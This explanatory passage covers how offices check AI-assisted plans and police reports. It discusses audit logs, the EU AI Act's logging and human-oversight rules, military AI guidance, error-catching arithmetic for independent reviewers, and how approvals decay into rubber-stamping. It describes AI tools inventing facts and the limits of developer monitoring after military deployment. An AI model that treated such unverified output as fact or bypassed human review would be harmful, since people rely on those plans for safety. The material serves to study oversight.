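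Even with retention on, some errors cannot be traced. Officers can type or dictate extra details before Draft One writes the draft, and Axon does not save those details, although the audit trail shows that the officer entered something. If the saved draft contains the sentence "The driver admitted drinking" and the recording contains no such admission, the software may have invented it or the officer may have added it. A reader who saw only the draft and the footage would probably blame the software, perhaps unfairly.

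The California law would not have covered the invented West Ham match. It defines AI only as systems that automatically draft police narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, and Copilot invented the match when answering a search. The law's requirements to disclose AI use and save the first draft are still good models for a planning office, which would also need to record the prompt, the passages and the edits.

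Rules vary elsewhere in the United States. *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post that relies on an August report in *Cowboy State Daily*, describes three Wyoming police departments that were testing AI for writing reports and examining evidence. No Wyoming law specifically required them to keep the original draft or disclose the use of AI. Prosecutors sometimes set their own conditions. By July 2025, prosecutors in King County, Washington, had decided not to accept any narrative produced with AI. In November 2026, prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies about disclosing the use of AI in police narratives (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

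### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, a category defined largely by lists of uses. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses one must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The logged events must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act does not specify that every prompt and answer be recorded. The six-month minimum is also short for planners, because an evacuation plan may go unused for years before a flood.

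These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, moved the starting date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies them. A police force that buys a listed system in 2027 could use it for about three years before the logging rules apply.

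Many planning assistants may not fall under those rules. Annex III includes systems that help police judge the reliability of evidence and systems that prioritize emergency calls. A general assistant that drafts an evacuation plan is not clearly on the list, even though a mistake in the plan could kill people.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army brigade in Europe that uses an assistant only to plan operations therefore has no logging duty under the Act, and any such duty must come from national law or the army's own rules. The exemption depends on how the software is used, not on who built it, so if the army lends the same assistant to a civilian rescue service, the Act can apply to that service's use of it.

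A separate duty to mark AI output took full effect on 2 December 2026, when the extra time for older systems ran out. Providers must put a machine-readable label on the text, images, audio and video their systems produce (Loyens & Loeff, *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*). The label can help someone recognise AI text, but it does not identify the prompt or the passages behind a sentence, so a planning office would still need its own tags.

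### Missing records

A planner who uses a chatbot on a personal phone leaves no entry in the office's log, so a missing entry does not prove that a person wrote the text. Blocking websites on office computers will not stop this, and harsh penalties give people a reason to hide it. An office will probably learn more if it provides a good approved assistant and lets staff declare outside use without punishment, as long as they save the question and answer. If nobody can say where a claim came from, the register should record its origin as unknown, and the claim needs a full trace.

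On classified networks, the log must be classified at least as highly as the most sensitive material in it. It may need more protection than any single document, because a month of prompts can reveal which places a headquarters is studying and what its staff do not know. Staff can keep the full log on the secure network and put only its record number in less sensitive documents. An investigator then needs access to both the log and the documents. In the case of the Chinese ship, such a log would at least have shown which chatbot the analyst used, which CNN could not establish.

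The developer of a model may be unable to help. Anthropic told a US appeals court in April 2026 that it can neither monitor nor shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company had an interest in saying this because the government had designated it a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use. Newsday describes the filing as an attempt to rebut that designation.

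Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports that Anthropic officials learned only afterwards that the military had used the company's tools to plan the 3 January raid into Venezuela. One company official also worried that Anthropic had not validated the model for compiling target lists. This is still largely the company's own account, so it adds more detail than independent support. A former senior military official quoted in the article guessed that developers had at most one or two people on site to help users.

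Other evidence points to close cooperation. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept sued to obtain. A company can still work closely with a customer on a contract without ever seeing the customer's prompts. The Pentagon's newer agreements with other developers also appear to give it more control over how it uses their models, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026).

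If a model repeatedly misreads cargo manifests on a classified network, its developer and other customers may never find out. The military itself has to keep the log, look for repeated errors and warn its other units. It could also write an unclassified example that produces the same error and send it to the developer.

A police software supplier can have better records of a department's AI use than the department does. When the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find the reports they had drafted with Axon's AI tool, Draft One, Axon exported a list from its internal tracking. By May 2026, Axon's guide described a usage report that agencies could run themselves.

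### Reading the logs

A complete record would not have stopped the false sentence about Mill Bridge. Every fact Kaur needed was in record 0417 from 8 September, but the order still went out because nobody opened the record until the depot manager called.

Draft One's audit trail has the same limitation. Its default settings block drafts for felonies and for incidents that ended in an arrest. If an officer gets round the block by changing the details of the incident, the trail shows both attempts, but this exposes the officer only if a supervisor looks. Agencies can also require officers to edit a draft before submitting it. The software can insert absurd sentences for them to remove, including one about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", or make them change between 10% and 40% of the words. A record of these steps proves that somebody edited the draft but not that they checked it,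 especially since moving words around counts as a change.

Reading every record would take too long. If 12 planners each make 40 requests a day, a colleague would need eight hours to read the 480 records at one minute each. It is more practical to search the log after an error and to read a small random sample. If a supervisor opens one record in 20 at random, a planner who creates 20 records a week has a 64% chance of having at least one opened.

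Planners may check more carefully when they expect a supervisor to review a sample of their records, but keeping a log is not evidence that they do. Lafayette's police could not list their AI-assisted reports, so their supervisors had no simple way to draw a sample. Washington Technology found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was monitoring the effects of AI on its users. The former military official suggested that the speed of deployment might be the reason. An office can test whether expecting review makes its own staff more careful by telling half of them that a supervisor will review some of their records each week, then comparing how many planted errors the two groups catch.

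Logs also contain private information. A prompt about Weir House might include residents' names and illnesses, and a police prompt might identify an informant. The office should restrict who can open the log, record each time someone does, and set a date for deletion. Keeping everything for ever is easier, and sometimes the software allows nothing else. Axon's guide states that agencies cannot delete a retained draft that is not linked to any evidence. But deleting a log too early is just as bad, because investigators may still need it. The county could reasonably keep its logs for the life of the plan, plus enough time to investigate any evacuation that used it.

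Staff have privacy interests too. If managers use the log to count how often people ask basic questions, some planners will go back to using their phones.

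## Reviewing the plan before it is approved

The false sentence about Mill Bridge reached the bus company because nobody was responsible for checking the record behind it. A review makes several people responsible for such checks before the person in charge approves the plan. It catches the most errors when each reviewer looks at something the others have not.

### From the author to the critic

The author first declares which parts of the plan came from an AI assistant and hands over the claim register with the log number of each AI passage. A written declaration that the author used no AI is also useful, because signing it may remind the author that a search tool counts as AI.

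The plan's author will usually have checked the assistant's work already. However, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that chat companies leave much of the oversight to their users, so the person who asked for the text also supervises it. An author with a deadline wants the text to be right and has already read it once without noticing anything wrong.

A second person therefore opens the sources for the claims that the decision depends on. The reviewer finds these by asking, for each claim in the register, whether the decision would change if it were false. In the evacuation plan, they are the level at which the bridge closes, the weight it can bear, the journey time, and the numbers of residents and beds. In the West Midlands, the claims about Amsterdam would have come first.

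The second person should get the register without the results column, since a row already marked "true" is likely to get only a quick look. For the most dangerous claims, it is worth leaving out the source column too. If Osei sees only "the school has 80 beds", Osei will probably telephone the school, but if the row also names the county's shelter list, Osei will probably open the list and find 80. The reviewer should also read the original task, because the register covers only what is in the draft, so it can't reveal an instruction that the assistant left out.

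Intelligence claims go to a specialist unit, which needs the original reports, not the draft's summary of them. The unit judges whether the source could have known what it reported, whether two reports have the same origin, and whether the draft states the claim with more certainty than the report does. If the unit wrote the report, a different analyst should check it. A rule that no intelligence is released without the unit's agreement would have made it hard for West Midlands Police to leave its intelligence commander out of the written report. The same step works for engineering or medical claims, with the bridge engineer or a doctor in place of the unit.

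Someone then argues the opposite case. All seven errors about Amsterdam supported excluding the away fans, and a colleague assigned to argue for admitting them would have had a reason to reread the Dutch reports. An appointed critic's objections are easy to discount because everyone knows that disagreeing is part of the job. It helps to ask the critic to name a record that would change the decision, and then to look for it.

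An AI assistant can help review a plan by writing questions about it. In their Modern War Institute article on Fort Polk, Lajeunesse and colleagues describe how the brigade's executive officer had an AI tool write pointed questions, such as what would happen to the plan for artillery support if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. The officer took the questions to the meeting where the staff synchronised the plan. A bad question wastes a minute of discussion, which is less harmful than a bad claim ending up in the order. But a question can also contain a false premise, so the staff shouldn't treat the facts in it as checked.

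### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of errors. If they are independent, the second also catches 60% of what the first missed, and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the errors remain. If the second catches only 30% of what the first missed, 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% remain.

Reviewers can work in separate rooms and still miss the same things, because some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose a year's plans contain 100 errors, of which 50 are wrong names and 50 are outdated figures. Each reviewer catches 90% of the wrong names and 30% of the outdated figures, which is 60% overall. The first leaves 5 names and 35 figures. What remains after that depends on how the next reviewer works:

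| After the first reviewer | Wrong names left | Outdated figures left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| A second reviewer using the same method | 0.5 | 24.5 | 25 |
| A second and a third using the same method | 0.05 | 17.2 | 17 |
| A second who ignores names and telephones whoever keeps each figure, catching 80% of the outdated ones | 5 | 7 | 12 |

Two people with different methods beat three with the same one.

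Reviewers who rely on the same summary are even less independent, because they all miss whatever it leaves out. Suppose the engineer's report says that buses can cross Mill Bridge when empty, and the assistant's summary omits "when empty". Two reviewers who check the plan against the summary will both miss the error, however careful they are, and adding more reviewers who read only the summary won't help. A well-written summary also gives reviewers less reason to open the report. Discussing the plan too early has a similar but milder effect, since people tend to follow up whatever the first speaker noticed. Reviewers should therefore write down their findings before they compare them.

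The comparison can also give a rough estimate of how many errors are left. If one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, then the second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If the second reviewer also found about half of all the errors, there are about 20 in total. The two lists contain 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is too low when reviewers tend to miss the same errors. In the example with 100 errors, two reviewers using the same method would have about 45 errors in common, and the calculation would give 5 remaining errors when there were actually 25.

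A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 10% of the sound claims by mistake, together they flag 19%. In a 40-claim plan with two errors, that is about seven of the 38 sound claims, and someone has to resolve each of those flags.

### Questions for the approving officer

The approving officer can't repeat all this work, but can find out in ten minutes whether anyone did it. These questions are enough for most plans:

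1. Which claims would change my decision if they were false?
2. Who opened the original source for each of them, and when was the information collected?
3. Which of them came from an AI assistant or from a summary?
4. Where sources agree, did they get the information separately?
5. What did the reviewers find wrong, and what did the critic say?
6. What is still unconfirmed, and what will we do if the answer is bad?
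7. When is the last moment we can stop?

The answer to the second question should include a name, a document and a date, not just "the staff validated it". The officer should also pick one claim and ask to see the source page. If nobody can produce it within a few minutes, the officer should place less trust in the other entries in the register.

"Nothing" is a possible answer to the fifth question, but it should prompt a follow-up question about how many sources the reviewers opened. With the ship report, the third question alone might have led somebody to go back to the manifest before aircraft took off.

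### Stopping the plan, and running out of time

Any reviewer should be able to put the plan on hold by marking a life-critical claim as false or unconfirmed. Only the approving officer, who should not be the plan's author, can lift the hold, and has to record the reason. Reviewers also need to know that they won't be penalized for placing a hold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists, among the conditions for effective oversight, that people must be able to override a system without harming their careers when managers are measuring output. After the order goes out, the people who receive it need a number to call, because they may know things that headquarters doesn't, as the depot manager did.

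Sometimes a decision is due before a claim has been checked. Suppose the river has reached the 3.4-metre trigger, and the engineer still hasn't said whether Mill Bridge can carry a full bus. If the river keeps rising at the rate the plan assumes, the bridge will close in three and a half hours. If loading and driving take two hours, the county's emergency director could delay the order for up to an hour and a half. Delay makes sense if the engineer is likely to answer in that time, but it uses up the safety margin. If the director waits an hour and the river then starts to rise twice as fast, the bridge will close 75 minutes later with residents still on the wrong side.

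The director could instead act only on verified claims. Suppose the engineer has already approved the county's minibuses in writing. Three of them, with 12 seats each, could move the 61 residents in two trips. This would take 75 minutes of driving plus two rounds of loading, so it is slower than using four buses, but it doesn't depend on the missing number.

A reversible step is best when neither of these is possible yet, or while one is being prepared. Staff can wake the residents, pack their medicines, call in the drivers and open the school. If the river falls, the only harm is a bad night. Driving frail people across town is much harder to undo, so it doesn't count as a reversible step. Keeping the Chinese ship under watch while an analyst reread the evidence would probably have left boarding possible later.

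Whichever the director chooses, the order should list the unconfirmed claims so that the people carrying it out know what to look for. Waiting is also a decision that carries risk, and the director should record it like the others.

### Reports from planning exercises

The Fort Polk brigade, which issued its warning order within an hour, is the best-documented case of a staff that used AI for planning and reviewed the results. Lajeunesse and colleagues judged that the AI tool extracted tasks and deadlines faster and with fewer errors than officers scanning the documents by hand. This is plausible, since tired officers skip things when they read a long order quickly. But they give no error count for either method, and reviewers notice a wrong task more easily than a missing one.

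The officers still consider checking important. They recommend that a brigade name the people who validate each type of product, keep one authoritative version of every document, and control changes to it. They would also forbid AI from writing the commander's intent or choosing the decisive operation without explicit human validation. They argue that adopting AI without such rules leaves a brigade worse off than not adopting it.

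At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, a small number of students had access to a language model during four of the five planning exercises of the 2024–25 academic year. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes how they used it, based on student surveys and the supplier's usage figures. Students used the tool most at the start of planning, especially in mission analysis. They also used it more for subjects outside their own field. For example, an Army artillery officer was much keener to use it when playing a logistics or information planner than when planning artillery.

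In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialities, saw less need for the model, and often found its answers redundant. Students also tended to ask one another before asking the model. The minority who kept using it in the later steps reported better answers, perhaps because they had learned how to ask.

Chapa and Cantu regard the low use as a problem of team design, and propose set checkpoints, such as mission analysis, the comparison of courses of action, and risk assessment, at which teams must bring in the model's output. The students used the model most on subjects they knew least about, where they would have been least able to recognise a mistake, and during mission analysis, on which all the later work depends. A reviewer could therefore start with passages that an author wrote outside their own speciality, and hold the first review after mission analysis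 instead of waiting for the finished order. The exercise did not measure errors, so it cannot show how many the students missed.

### Does review cancel the gain in speed?

At Fort Polk, the staff had a first draft of an order 50 minutes after the plans officer began to speak. Checking 40 claims at 15 minutes each takes one person ten hours, twelve times as long as the draft took. Adding a second reader, a specialist unit and a critic could easily make the staff slower than it was without AI.

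Delay can also kill people. Gallitelli (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that forces need to act effectively before the enemy does, but he warns against overreliance on the software's output. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, goes further in the January AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself. He writes that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fielding AI, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

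The strategy is about how fast the department adopts AI. It could make orders harder to check, though it does not tell planners to skip checking them. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release, so reviewers who have learned one model's typical mistakes would have to start again with the next. He also requires the department to measure speed, usage and effect on the mission, but does not require it to count false claims.

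Checking need not take too long, because nobody has to check everything or do it alone. If the decision rests on five claims, checking them takes one person 75 minutes, or five people 15. They can do much of this while others are still drafting. The brigade's 23 hours per order apparently included the time its section chiefs spent finding errors, and the brigade still met the rule of leaving two thirds of the time to subordinate units. Lajeunesse and colleagues write that speed without such discipline produces "faster confusion".

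Neither side has good measurements. No brigade has planned the same operation with light and heavy review and compared the results, and the Fort Polk article doesn't report how many hours checking took. A rough calculation can still help in a particular case. If an hour of review would cut the chance of a serious error from 10% to 4%, the review is worth doing as long as the delay does less than 6% as much harm as the error would. Delaying a police plan for a football match three weeks away will usually do far less harm than that. Delaying a counterattack that must begin before dawn may do more, in which case a commander can reasonably proceed with only two or three claims checked.

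### Human oversight rules

The EU AI Act has the most detailed duty. Article 14, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) says the law requires a person who is able to override the system, not just one who is present.

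Article 14 also prohibits acting on a system's remote identification of a person, for example from a face on camera, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters for the reasons in the arithmetic above. But national or EU law can lift the requirement for policing and border control where it would be disproportionate, so it may not bind many of the people who use such systems most.

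These duties have the same start date, scope and military exemption as the logging rules. Verfassungsblog notes that the exemption for national security is hard to apply because the line between national and public security is unclear. Police planning for a terrorist threat at a stadium could count as either.

Organisations that use AI, including ordinary assistants, originally had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the July 2026 amendments now require them only to support staff in developing that knowledge, not to guarantee any particular level.

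US military guidance puts most of the burden of checking AI output on the user. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) makes everyone who uses GenAI.mil responsible for verifying its output before official use, and accountable for the product. It does not mention a second reader. The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) calls for a "robust review process", which "may" include human expertise. For public affairs, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5400.19* (2025) requires relevant staff to verify that official information is appropriate to release, which is different from verifying that it is true.

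The Pentagon also set out six principles for responsible AI in a 2021 memo. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each from a different military AI project. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project once it was in use. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. The projects included target recognition and support for tactical decisions, so the survey is weak evidence about staff who draft orders with a chatbot. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

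The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1*, its main AI policy since 2024, calls for "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) summarises earlier principles that require the means of control to be clearly defined. A headquarters still has to name the people who will review a plan and set the questions they will ask.

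The College of Policing's guidance is more practical. Its training on Microsoft Copilot tells officers to consider the source, sense and impact of an output before relying on it. Officers remain accountable for what they use, and need specific approval to use Copilot for evidence. The course takes about ten minutes, which is long enough to learn the rule but not to practise it on a draft with errors in it. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* reports that the head of the national Police.AI centre has also told forces in England and Wales to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. The pause may not cover safety plans for football matches, the kind of document in which the invented West Ham match appeared.

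### When a signature becomes a formality

All of these rules depend on a reviewer actually checking the plan. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who rubber-stamps a machine's output provides no meaningful oversight, even if the procedure formally includes a human. A required signature may even do harm if nobody has checked the plan, because later readers will take it as evidence that someone did.

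The risk grows with the number of documents. An officer with an hour to approve 30 plans has two minutes for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes how approval of every output tends to become automatic as volume rises. It also cites a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk assessment tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their earlier habits. A hurried planner would drift towards the machine's output instead of away from it, but in both cases old habits can outlast a new procedure.

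The same work recommends several remedies that suit a planning office. Reviewers should give a reason when they agree with the machine as well as when they disagree. Managers should limit the workload and audit some of the approvals. But they should be careful about rewarding the number of completed reviews, because that encourages quantity over careful checking. Gallitelli recalls that American units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy deaths because their superiors measured progress by body count.

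Regulators have a similar choice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a qualified officer signed, but finding out whether the officer would have noticed a mistake takes an experiment. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* adds that a pass mark is hard to set when nobody can say exactly what counts as safe enough. A planning office can avoid part of this problem by planting errors in an old plan, because it then knows which errors the reviewer should find.

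The office's approval records can also reveal that an officer has stopped reading the plans. If 5% of plans contain a serious error and a careful officer would catch 60% of those, the officer should return about 3% of plans, or six in 200. The chance of returning none would be only about two in a thousand. If an officer has approved 200 plans in a row, either the drafts are much better than the office thinks or the officer has stopped reading them. Auditing 20 of the approved plans against their sources should help the office tell which.
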